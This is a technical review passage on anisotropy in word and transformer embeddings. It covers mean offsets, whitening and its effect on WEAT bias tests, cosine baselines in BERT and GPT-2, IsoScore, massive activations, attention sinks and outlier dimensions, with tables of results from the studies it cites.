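Word vectors also have a mean offset and unequal variance. Mimno and Thompson (2017) reported that skip-gram vectors largely point the same way. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found a non-zero mean in all five sets of English vectors they examined. The last column below shows $m/(m+t)$, the formula from the worked example, calculated from their figures. These values are approximate, and somewhat too high where vector lengths vary a lot.

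| Vectors | Average length | Length of the mean | Expected cosine of unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (Google News) | 2.04 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| GloVe (Common Crawl) | 8.30 | 3.15 | 0.14 |
| RAND-WALK (Wikipedia) | 2.27 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| CBOW (Wikipedia) | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Skip-gram (Wikipedia) | 2.32 | 1.25 | 0.29 |

These backgrounds are small compared with those of BERT and GPT-2, but a cosine of 0.3 between two skip-gram vectors would still be uninformative by itself. After centering, roughly the first ten principal directions of the 300-coordinate vectors also had much more variance than the rest.

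Mu and Viswanath propose a short procedure:

1. Subtract the mean of the whole vocabulary from every word vector.
2. Find the principal directions of the centered vectors.
3. Subtract from each vector its components along the top $D$ directions.

*All-but-the-Top* recommends setting $D$, the number of directions removed, to about one hundredth of the number of coordinates, and uses three directions for word2vec and two for GloVe. The procedure deletes these directions, whereas whitening would shrink them to the size of the others. The printed formula has a small flaw, which *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) repeats. It calculates the components to subtract using the original vector instead of the centered one. Take the vector (5, 3, 1), a mean of (4, 1, 0) and a top direction of (0, 1, 0). Centering gives (1, 2, 1), and removing the top direction should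 leave (1, 0, 1), but the formula gives (1, −1, 1). The extra −1 is the same for every word, so the processed vectors have a small nonzero mean.

The deleted directions seem to encode how common a word is. When Mu and Viswanath plotted each word's position along the top two directions, frequent and rare words lay in visibly different parts of the plot. So a rarity shift like the one in the worked example would lie partly along these directions.

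Mu and Viswanath tested the procedure by comparing cosines with people's ratings of how similar two words are. Over seven sets of ratings, the rank correlation (multiplied by 100) rose by an average of about 1 point for word2vec and 2.4 for GloVe, although one of the GloVe results fell by 2.6. For sentences, represented by the average of their word vectors, GloVe gained 7.6 points and word2vec only 0.6. Word2vec's smaller gains are consistent with its vectors already being much more evenly spread than GloVe's by Mu and Viswanath's measure. However, that measure adds up exponentials of dot products, so GloVe's vectors look less even partly because they are about four times longer.

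Analogy scores rose by only 0.5 points for word2vec and 0.3 for GloVe. Mu and Viswanath suggest that the subtraction in the analogy already cancels the mean and part of the leading directions. This explains only part of the result, because the mean cancels in $a^* - a$ but remains in $b$. The remaining mean hardly changes which candidate comes first, since every candidate word also contains the mean and each dot product therefore increases by about the same amount. A mean offset therefore did little to inflate the analogy scores, and a good analogy score doesn't show that a space has no mean offset.

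### Are the offsets themselves parallel?

Fournier and colleagues avoid the search for a nearest word and measure the cosines between offsets directly. They report two numbers for each relation. One is the average cosine between its offsets. The other is the pairing score from their shuffling test, for which chance is 0.5. The word2vec results, averaged over the relations in each group, were:

| Relations | Average offset cosine, true pairs | Same, shuffled pairs | Pairing score |
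|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (such as plurals and verb forms) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation (words formed from other words) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic (such as capitals and animal sounds) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic (such as synonyms and antonyms) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflectional relations pass clearly and derivational relations pass moderately. Encyclopedic relations, which include the famous capitals, are only slightly above chance. Their offsets are more parallel than those of derivation, but most of that similarity remains when the pairs are shuffled, so that part reflects the gap between the two classes of words rather than the pairing. Pairing words from the encyclopedic categories with words from unrelated categories gave offsets with an average cosine of 0.223, higher than for the true pairs. The average was zero when both words were drawn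 at random.

The order varied between sets of vectors. ConceptNet Numberbatch, which also draws on a database of facts about words, had the highest pairing scores for all four groups, including 0.924 for inflection and 0.674 for the encyclopedic relations. In the input vectors of GPT-2, derivation (0.732) scored higher than inflection (0.651), and both groups of semantic relations scored close to 0.5. Numberbatch had scored well below word2vec and GloVe on inflection in the usual analogy test.

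Shuffling controls for both unequal variance and the gap between the classes, because the shuffled offsets come from the same words. However, a high pairing score does not identify what the common step represents. Suppose plural nouns are usually rarer than their singulars, and each plural lies close to its own singular. Every true offset is then the frequency shift plus a little noise, while the shuffled offsets have the same shift plus much more noise. The pairing score would be high even if the vectors had no plural direction. Fournier and colleagues did not balance their pairs by frequency or remove the leading directions first, so their result for inflection shows that the step is regular, but not that it encodes grammar alone.

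Plots are weaker evidence than either number. Papers often illustrate analogies by projecting the words onto their top two principal directions and drawing a line between the words in each pair. Schluter points out that if the two kinds of word, such as countries and capitals, form two clusters, the projection will include the direction from one cluster to the other. The lines will then look parallel even if someone has shuffled which capital goes with which country.

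Even where the offsets are not parallel, a flat boundary may still separate the first words of the pairs from the second. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) finds that offsets within a relation vary a lot and assumes only that such a boundary exists. A linear probe tests this weaker claim, but the test requires words held out from the fitting, since 100 words in 300 dimensions can almost always be separated perfectly whatever their labels.

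Baselines far above zero also occur in current models. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared the arrangement of differences among water words (icy, cold, boiling) with that of differences among Celsius temperatures in a small Gemma model. The rank correlation was 0.62, but shuffled labels gave 0.31 on average.

### Association tests on whitened vectors

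The Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017, also treats cosines between word vectors as similarity in meaning, and uses them to measure social bias. In one example, it scores each flower and insect name by taking the name's average cosine with 25 pleasant words and subtracting its average cosine with 25 unpleasant ones. The effect size $d$ is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. A permutation test then reassigns the names to the two groups at random to see how often chance produces a difference at least as large.

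A mean offset alone should hardly affect this test. The offset pushes all cosines towards a common value, which cancels when the test subtracts one average from another. It also shrinks the difference between groups and the standard deviation by the same factor, so $d$ stays almost the same if vector lengths vary little. Unequal variance doesn't cancel, because it gives a few directions most of the influence over every score.

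Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, ran the ten standard tests before and after ZCA whitening, on seven models. They estimated the whitening from up to 100,000 vocabulary items for the word vectors, and added a small constant to each variance. Of the 70 results, 22 crossed the 5% significance threshold in one direction or the other, but 18 of those concern transformers. GloVe and word2vec lost four significant results between them and gained none:

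| Test | GloVe, $d$ before → after | word2vec, $d$ before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.17 → 1.18 | 1.54 → 1.32 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 1.30 → 1.16 | 1.63 → 1.03 |
| European- and African-American names, 32 each | 0.95 → 0.24 (lost) | 0.67 → 0.22 (lost) |
| Same, 16 names each (two versions) | 1.32 → 0.81 | 1.31 → 0.78 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.72 → 1.63 | 1.89 → 1.81 |
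| Maths and arts, male and female terms | 1.28 → 1.27 | 0.97 → 0.09 (lost) |
| Science and arts, male and female terms | 1.09 → 0.94 | 1.14 → 0.59 (lost) |
| Mental and physical disease, temporary and permanent | 1.30 → 1.08 | 1.38 → 1.14 |
| Young and old people's names, pleasantness | 0.75 → 0.39 (never significant) | 0.72 → 0.33 (never significant) |

The name tests changed most consistently. Both sets of vectors lost the association between race and pleasantness in the version with 32 names per group. In the versions with 16 names, it shrank by about 40% but stayed significant. The original finding therefore keeps its direction but looks weaker. The loss for science and arts is less informative, since an effect of 0.59 is still medium-sized and the test has only eight words per group. The clearest loss is for maths and arts in word2vec, where the effect nearly disappeared, although GloVe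 kept it in full.

Whether whitening gives better results depends on the vectors. For GloVe, whitening improved agreement with human similarity ratings on all three benchmarks, raising it from 0.48 to 0.59 on one of them. For word2vec, whose average cosine was only 0.06 before whitening, agreement fell slightly on two benchmarks and rose slightly on the third. Three of the four lost results come from word2vec, where there is little independent reason to prefer the whitened space. Ono and colleagues also used a smaller GloVe model than Caliskan and colleagues, and they did not test centering alone or vary the constant. They don't claim that the earlier findings are wrong, and they recommend reporting results before and after whitening side by side.

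## BERT and GPT-2: why any two words looked alike

In BERT and GPT-2, two early transformers, the vectors of unrelated tokens often have cosines far higher than the 0.1 or so typical of word vectors. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that two random words in the last layer of GPT-2 have a cosine close to 1. Later work attributed most of this similarity to a few coordinates, which undermines some of the paper's conclusions.

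### High cosines between random words

Ethayarajh measured how much a word's vector depends on its sentence in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model. The input sentences came from similarity benchmarks in which words such as "dog" appear in several contexts. For each layer, the paper reports a word's self-similarity, which is the average cosine between its vectors in different sentences. It also reports a baseline, the average cosine between the vectors of randomly sampled words.

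If all directions were equally likely, the baseline would be zero. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also tended to have higher baselines in higher layers, with exceptions. The only layer without a raised baseline was ELMo's input layer, whose vectors do not depend on context.

Ethayarajh recognised that a high baseline changes how the other measurements should be interpreted. If random words have a cosine of 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's vectors in different contexts are less alike than the vectors of unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the baseline from every measurement. After this adjustment, self-similarity fell towards the higher layers in all three models and was lowest in GPT-2's last layer, whose representations Ethayarajh described as almost maximally context-specific.

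Subtraction only partly corrects for a mean offset. In the worked example, two vectors whose deviations from the mean have a cosine of $c$ had a measured cosine of about $(m + tc)/(m+t)$. Subtracting the baseline, $m/(m+t)$, leaves

$$\text{measured} - \text{baseline} \approx c\,(1 - \text{baseline})$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.5 for two uses of the same word. The adjusted similarity is 0.2 if the baseline is 0.6, but 0.005 if the baseline is 0.99. A layer with a baseline near 1 will look almost completely context-specific whatever its vectors encode. Dividing the adjusted value by (1 − baseline) would recover $c$ if vector lengths vary little.

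The paper also concludes that one fixed vector per word could explain less than 5% of the variance in that word's contextual vectors. The reported numbers do not fit the printed definition. Ethayarajh defines the explained share as the largest squared singular value of the matrix of a word's vectors, divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. The definition includes no centering, so for vectors of equal length the share must be at least their average cosine, because the direction of their mean already accounts for that much. In GPT-2's layers 2 to 8, where even random words have an average cosine of 0.6, the share should be at least 60%, but the paper reports about 30% before any adjustment.

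The calculation may have centered the vectors. If so, the 5% describes how a word's vectors vary around their average, not how well the average could replace them. The paper's benchmarks suggest that a single vector per word can replace them quite well. Ethayarajh built a fixed vector for each word from the first principal component of its vectors in BERT's first layer. These beat both GloVe and FastText word vectors on six of nine tests of similarity, analogy and categorisation.

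### Splitting a cosine into coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel asked whether the high baseline comes from the whole vector or from a few coordinates. They used the fact that a cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate. For example, the cosine of $u$ = (10, 1, 2) and $v$ = (10, 2, −1) is 100/105, or 0.95. The first coordinate contributes 0.95, the second 0.02 and the third −0.02, so the vectors look alike only because of the first coordinate. Averaging each coordinate's term over many random pairs gives its contribution to the average cosine.

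Timkey and van Schijndel ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) and XLNet (another transformer), and sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens. To test how much the cosines depend on the coordinate that contributes most, they deleted it, recomputed the cosine of every pair and squared the correlation between the old and new values. This $r^2$ is 1 if the deletion leaves the pattern of similarities intact and 0 if the new cosines have no linear relationship to the old ones.

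| Model and layer | Average cosine | Shares of the top three coordinates | $r^2$ after deleting the top one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5%, 26.9%, 26.5% | 0.967 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3%, 13.1%, 7.8% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4%, 0.3%, 0.2% | 0.046 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6%, 0.5%, 0.5% | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa, layer 11 | 0.696 | 66.6%, 25.2%, 3.1% | 0.591 |
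| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3%, 26.2%, 2.0% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6%, 0.1%, 0.0% | 0.124 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3%, 0.3%, 0.2% | 0.028 |

In word2vec and GloVe, the average cosine was only 0.10 to 0.13, and no coordinate contributed more than about 11% of it. Deleting the top coordinate left an $r^2$ of 0.998 for word2vec and 0.987 for GloVe.

The dominant coordinates have means far from zero. For two unrelated tokens, the product $u_iv_i$ averages to the squared mean of coordinate $i$, so a coordinate's share of the average cosine is roughly its squared mean divided by the squared length of the mean vector. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate has a mean of 180, while the other 767 average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. That one coordinate contributes about 32,400 to a typical vector's squared length and the others together add only about 460,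 so the cosine between two vectors in this layer depends almost entirely on that coordinate.

A coordinate that varies widely around a mean of zero adds nothing to the average cosine, so it would not appear among the top three. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dominant coordinates have both large means and exceptionally large variances, so the method still identified them.

Deleting one coordinate changes GPT-2's layer 11 very little because three coordinates contribute almost equally. Timkey and van Schijndel report that deleting more coordinates lowers $r^2$ to 0.35 in layer 11 and 0.23 in layer 12. But the paper gives identical values for three and five deletions in every transformer, so at least one set is probably wrong.

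$r^2$ can be low even when the deleted coordinate barely varies. Suppose a coordinate is exactly 10 for every token, and the remaining coordinates of two tokens are orthogonal. If the remaining coordinates of each token have length 2, the cosine is 100/104, or 0.96. If they have length 10, it is 100/200, or 0.5. The constant coordinate makes the cosine depend on the length of the remaining coordinates. The earlier rule, that the other coordinates determine the ranking of pairs when one coordinate is steady, therefore holds only when these lengths vary little.

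### The effect on predictions and on similarity ratings

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the model relies heavily on the coordinates that dominate the cosine. They set each coordinate to zero in turn, in each of the last four layers, and measured how much the predictions changed, using KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the last layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate the cosine had almost no influence on the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's contribution to the cosine and its influence on the predictions was smaller in BERT.

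This shows that a coordinate can affect cosine similarity and the model's behaviour to different degrees, but not that the dominant coordinates are useless. Zeroing a dominant coordinate often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one. The test also covered only the last third of each network, and other experiments found that outlier dimensions matter a good deal to the model.

These coordinates depend strongly on punctuation and position, and in several layers they take distinctive values for the full stop or the first token of a passage. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine between two opening tokens is above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. Two vectors may therefore have a high cosine because both tokens came first, whatever the words were.

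Timkey and van Schijndel then checked the cosines against people's ratings of how similar two words are, using four datasets with 4,577 word pairs in total. They gave each word one vector per layer, averaged over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardisation improved the agreement in nearly every layer of every model, except in BERT's early layers. Earlier studies had found that the last layers agree poorly with human judgements, and some researchers had concluded that these layers specialise in the training task and lose general information about meaning. After standardisation, the last layers improved greatly and did about as well as the middle layers.

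Centering alone helped most models but not the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, as we would expect if the dominant coordinates there also have large variances. Removing the top seven principal directions left the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 in poor agreement with the ratings, and removing any other number of directions did not fix this in GPT-2. The test shows that information about a word's general meaning survives in the last layers, but because each vector is an average over hundreds of sentences, it is weaker evidence about what a single activation encodes.

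In a repeat of Ethayarajh's measurements with the top five coordinates deleted, the average cosine between random tokens never exceeded 0.25 in any layer of any model, and vectors of the same word were clearly more alike than random ones throughout. The claim that the last layers retain little of a word's identity therefore depends on a few coordinates. Raw cosines between random words, with all coordinates included, are still high.

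### Average cosine and IsoScore

Papers after 2019 often used the average cosine as a general measure of anisotropy, although it responds to the mean offset and not to unequal variance. Rudman and colleagues list six requirements for a measure of even spread, including that it should ignore the mean, the overall scale and any rotation of the cloud. In their tests the average cosine met only the requirement about rotation. (The requirements follow from their own definition of isotropy, which excludes the mean, so it is no surprise that their own measure passes all six.)

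That measure, IsoScore, starts by rotating the cloud so that its principal directions lie along the axes. It collects the variances along these directions into a list, rescales the list and measures how far it is from a list of equal numbers. The published formula takes several more steps, but it simplifies to

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\text{participation ratio} - 1}{n - 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of coordinates. The score is 1 when the variance is the same in every direction and 0 when all of it lies along one line.

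Average cosine and IsoScore give different results on the invented clouds with 1,000 coordinates. The cloud with equal variances and a mean of 2 in every coordinate has an average cosine of 0.8 and an IsoScore of 1. The stretched cloud, after centering, has an average cosine of 0 and a participation ratio of about 39, so its IsoScore is 0.04. Neither measure detects the rare values of 100 in the two-coordinate cloud, which has an average cosine near 0 and an IsoScore of 1.

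Rudman and colleagues applied IsoScore to GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) on Wikipedia text. No layer scored above 0.18, which in 768 dimensions corresponds to a participation ratio of at most about 139. GPT and GPT-2 scored close to the minimum, with nearly all their variance along one direction. The scores did not fall significantly with depth, whereas Ethayarajh's baseline mostly rose. The two results are compatible because the mean can move further from zero while the variance stays just as concentrated.

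Rudman and colleagues also found lower average cosines than earlier studies, and suggested that those studies had sampled too few pairs, sometimes only 1,000. Sample size is unlikely to explain the difference. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03. Timkey and van Schijndel sampled 500,000 pairs and still found averages of 0.64 and 0.885 in GPT-2's last two layers.

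### Where the anisotropy comes from

Researchers disagree about the cause, partly because they are explaining different things. An influential early account, by Gao and co-authors (2019), concerns rare words and the vectors that turn activations into predictions. Training lowers the loss, −log P(correct token), and the gradient of this loss with respect to the unembedding vector $\gamma(y')$ of a wrong token is

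$$P(y' \mid x)\,\lambda(x)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the last activation. Every training step thus moves the vectors of wrong tokens a little way in the direction opposite to the current activation. A common token is often the correct answer, and then moves the other way. A rare token is almost always wrong, so the vectors of rare tokens drift together, away from the average activation. Many models use the same matrix for reading tokens in and for predicting them ("weight tying"), and in those the drift also affects the input.

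This account can explain why the vectors of rare tokens point the same way, but not why one coordinate out of 768 has a mean of 180. The softmax depends only on dot products, which don't change when all the vectors are rotated together, so it gives no reason for any particular coordinate to be large. The cause must be something in the model or its training that treats coordinates differently. Layer normalisation, which rescales activations between computations, does this by multiplying each coordinate by its own learned factor. Kovaleva and co-authors (2021) attributed much of the outlier problem in BERT to these factors, and Luo and co-authors (2021) pointed to the vectors that encode a token's position.

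Godey and co-authors (2024) argue that high cosines come from self-attention, the operation by which a token's vector draws on other tokens' vectors. They report similar anisotropy in transformers trained on data other than text, where an explanation based on rare words does not directly apply. But *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports that the larger Pythia models, which are ordinary transformers trained to predict text, have no strong anisotropy. If so, neither self-attention nor next-token prediction is enough to produce it, although both could make it more likely.

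In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) returned to word frequency. They tracked the input vectors of tokens across checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive stages of training) and measured how far each vector moved from its average position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent tokens stayed closer to their average, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. The correlation was weak in one EuroBERT model (−0.2) and slightly positive in a larger one (0.1). Bernas and colleagues suggest this may be because EuroBERT's training data were balanced across languages or because its training task hides half of the tokens.

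They also argue that training reinforces the directions along which activations already vary, and report that gradients are unusually large along these directions. This would let an initial imbalance grow, whatever caused it. However, the correlation between frequency and movement during training does not show that frequency caused the imbalance, and it was measured on input vectors rather than on the activations of later layers.

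### Whether an even spread is desirable

An even spread can be the wrong goal, although the early papers treated anisotropy as a defect. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* argues that an even spread conflicts with clustering. Points in a good cluster lie close together and far from other clusters, but by the paper's argument, equal variance in all directions requires every pair of points to be far apart, even pairs in the same cluster. An even spread also conflicts with linear classification, which works best when all the points with one label collapse to a single location.

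To test the argument, the paper adjusted vectors directly so that a linear classifier could label them better. It used sentence vectors for two tasks, including telling positive from negative reviews, and word2vec vectors for two others, including identifying parts of speech. Over 1,000 training steps, the clusters became tighter and IsoScore fell in all four tasks. The correlation between cluster tightness and IsoScore ranged from −0.81 to −0.98.

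The paper acknowledges that its mathematics is incomplete, and its general claim is too strong. For example, four tight clusters in two dimensions at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have equal variance in every direction and an IsoScore of 1. The same arrangement works in any number of dimensions, with two clusters on each axis. The argument holds when there are few clusters relative to the number of dimensions, because $k$ tight clusters vary in at most $k - 1$ directions. A model that strongly separates a handful of categories in 768 dimensions must therefore have unequal variance across directions.

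If a model separates French text from English text by a large distance along one direction, that direction will have high variance in a mixed collection of texts. Whitening would shrink that variance to match the other directions, weakening the most visible trace of the concept.

The evidence from applications is mixed, which fits this argument. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* reviews studies in which a more even spread of vectors improved graded similarity judgements, retrieval and transfer between languages. But Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) found that highly anisotropic vectors can give high-quality clusters of texts. Ding and co-authors (2022) advised against evening out transformer vectors to improve performance on particular tasks, and Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) found that encouraging anisotropy during further training helped on many tasks.

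### Ranks, single directions and full whitening

Two studies from 2026 compare corrections of different strength. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, left the vectors unchanged and tested 19 similarity measures on 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs with human labels. One measure compares only the order of the coordinates. It would replace (180, 0.5, −0.3, 0.1) with the ranks (4, 3, 1, 2), so 180 would count only as the largest of four values, or of 768 in a real model.

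Ten of the models had no dominant coordinate, and for these the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with human labels by only 0.001 on average. In the other nine, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, and the rank-based measure improved on cosine's average correlation of 0.324 by 0.053. Measures that sum the absolute differences between coordinates also did better than cosine.

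Across the 19 models, the gain from switching measures had a correlation of 0.95 with the largest coordinate's share of the variance, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case. The correlation was 0.69 for the average cosine and only about 0.55 for IsoScore and the participation ratio. Part of this gap comes from GPT-2, and the gap was smaller when Parupudi compared rankings. Still, it suggests that the size of the largest variance is more informative about this problem than a summary of all the variances.

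To test whether the dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed the top ten principal directions from each model. In the nine affected models, the correlation for cosine rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the other measures shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. In the ten unaffected models, removing the top ten lowered the correlation by 0.014, so their leading directions held useful information. The affected models probably lost some useful information too, but the benefit of the removal was larger.

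Dominant coordinates appeared in every ordinary language model tested except multilingual BERT. Among the models trained further to make cosines match similarity in meaning, only E5-Mistral had them. Interpretability researchers mostly study ordinary language models, for which raw cosines are least reliable.

Ren, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, change the vectors but still compare them by cosine. They studied models built for comparing texts, most of which scale every output vector to length 1. For such vectors, the expected cosine of two unrelated texts is the squared length of the mean vector. They tested corrections ranging from subtracting the mean to whitening in every direction on five of the models, using an average of several hundred tasks per model. The table shows the change in the average score, in percentage points.

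| Model | Length of the mean | Expected cosine | Subtract the mean | Remove the mean's direction | Center, then remove the top direction | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 0.72 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | 0.58 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| bge-base | 0.59 | 0.35 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | 0.35 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
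| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Full whitening made every model worse. Ren and colleagues kept all the directions and added only one millionth to each variance, which does little to limit the noise that whitening amplifies. Keeping only the leading directions might work better, but they did not test this. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing, which suggests that the small gains from removing the mean's direction are real. In a larger comparison of 38 models, removing the mean's direction improved classification by more than two standard errors in 29 models and worsened it by that much in none. The proportion that would benefit in general is probably lower, because they deliberately added models with large means to this group.

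The gains are small even for e5-large-instruct, where two unrelated texts have an expected cosine of 0.72. Many of the benchmark tasks depend only on which texts are most similar, and a mean offset hardly changes that order, as with the word analogies. But a claim that two concept vectors are similar because their cosine is 0.7 depends on the value itself, and in this model two unrelated texts would have about the same cosine.

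## Massive activations and outlier dimensions in large models

If a few coordinates contribute most of a cosine, they can be deleted before measuring angles, but this is only safe if they hold nothing the researcher is looking for. Large models have two kinds of extreme values. Massive activations occur on a few tokens and barely change from one text to another, while outlier dimensions are large on most tokens and can carry information about the text.

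### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and examined the residual stream in a middle layer. Of roughly 40,000 numbers, at most four were enormous. They count a number as a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is about 1,000 times the median or more. (They use "activation" for a single number, not for a token's whole vector.) In each model, the massive activations lie in the same two coordinates for every text:

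| Model | Largest size | Median size | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | the first token, and the first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | the first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | the first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

Massive activations appear abruptly, in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B. They stay nearly constant through the middle layers and shrink in the last few. They also vary little between texts. Over 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, or about 1%. Ordinary activations usually have a standard deviation larger than the magnitude of their average.

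Sun and colleagues tested whether the models need these values by changing them in the layer where they first appear and running the rest of the model as usual. Setting them to zero raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729 in LLaMA2-13B and to infinity in LLaMA2-7B. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm.

They then set the massive activations to their average instead. Perplexity on the same text did not change in either model, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests changed by at most 0.02 percentage points. So the models depend on these values being present, but the values carry little information about any particular text. A value that is the same for every text cannot encode a concept that some texts have and others lack.

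### Attention sinks

A transformer passes information between tokens through attention heads. For each token, a head computes a query and takes its dot product with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. Softmax turns these dot products into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Because of this constraint, a head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to pass on. Much of the weight then goes to the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call such a token an attention sink.

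Massive activations help produce attention sinks because each activation vector is rescaled to a standard size before it enters an attention head. In LLaMA2-13B, the first token's vector has values of about −1,278 and −788 in two coordinates, while its other values are typically about 0.4. Dividing by the vector's length turns the two large values into −0.85 and −0.52 and the typical value into about 0.0003. Almost nothing about the token's meaning remains, so the head receives nearly the same vector for every text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the same process in the Llama and Qwen model families.

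Sun and colleagues found that from layer 3 onwards, LLaMA2-7B attends mostly to the two tokens with massive activations. These tokens add nearly the same vector to a head's output for every token that attends to them, so the head in effect adds a constant vector. To test this explanation, they trained a small GPT-2 model in which every head had an extra learned key and value that did not depend on the text. It performed as well as a standard GPT-2 but developed no massive activations.

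The order of events across layers fits this account. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the largest jump in first-token activation values came two layers before the largest jump in attention to that token in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

### Outlier dimensions

Outlier dimensions and massive activations can occur in different coordinates. Sun and colleagues applied an existing definition of outlier dimensions, which requires large values on at least 6% of tokens in most texts, and found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these coordinates had massive activations. The distinction is less clear in GPT-2, where the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity reach values of up to 3,000 and the massive activations occur only on the first token.

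Each BERT layer ends with layer normalisation, which multiplies each coordinate by a scaling factor and adds a constant. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) used these two weights to identify outlier dimensions. In BERT-base, both weights were unusually large at coordinates 308 and 381 in at least half of the layers. Setting the weights at these two coordinates to zero in all 12 layers changes only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, but raised the loss on held-out text from 2.30 to 4.53. In RoBERTa, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Deleting randomly chosen coordinates had almost no effect.

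When Kovaleva and colleagues trained BERT on a task and then deleted both coordinates, scores fell by 9 to 44 points, depending on the task. When they deleted the coordinates before this training, scores fell by at most 2.9 points. The trained model depends on these coordinates, but if they are deleted before training, others can mostly take over their role.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that the size of a token's value in these coordinates correlates with how common the token is in the training data. For coordinate 381, the correlation was strongest in the middle layers, where deleting the coordinate also did the most damage. For coordinate 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but deleting the coordinate hurt the model's word predictions mostly in the later layers.

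To test whether frequency causes the outliers, they trained three medium-sized BERT models from scratch. The first was trained on ordinary text with a separator token after each sentence, and the second on text with about a tenth as many separators. Both developed a coordinate whose deletion sharply reduced accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 79.6% to 66.9% in the first model and from 79.2% to 47.4% in the second. In the third model's training text, random rare words replaced many of the common ones. Deleting that model's worst outlier lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points.

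This supports a role for frequency, although there was only one model per condition and the replacement also damaged the grammar of the text. Word frequency can't be the whole explanation, because Puccetti and colleagues also found outliers in a model trained on images. Deleting two coordinates in that model lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on a test with 100 kinds of object.

### Predicting common words

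*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of what outlier dimensions do, based on the last layer of larger models. The researchers ran eight models on 50,000 passages and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value across the passages was among the largest 1% of all last-layer values. They then measured each model's next-token accuracy with the outliers set to zero, and again with all other coordinates set to zero.

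| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Outliers deleted | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
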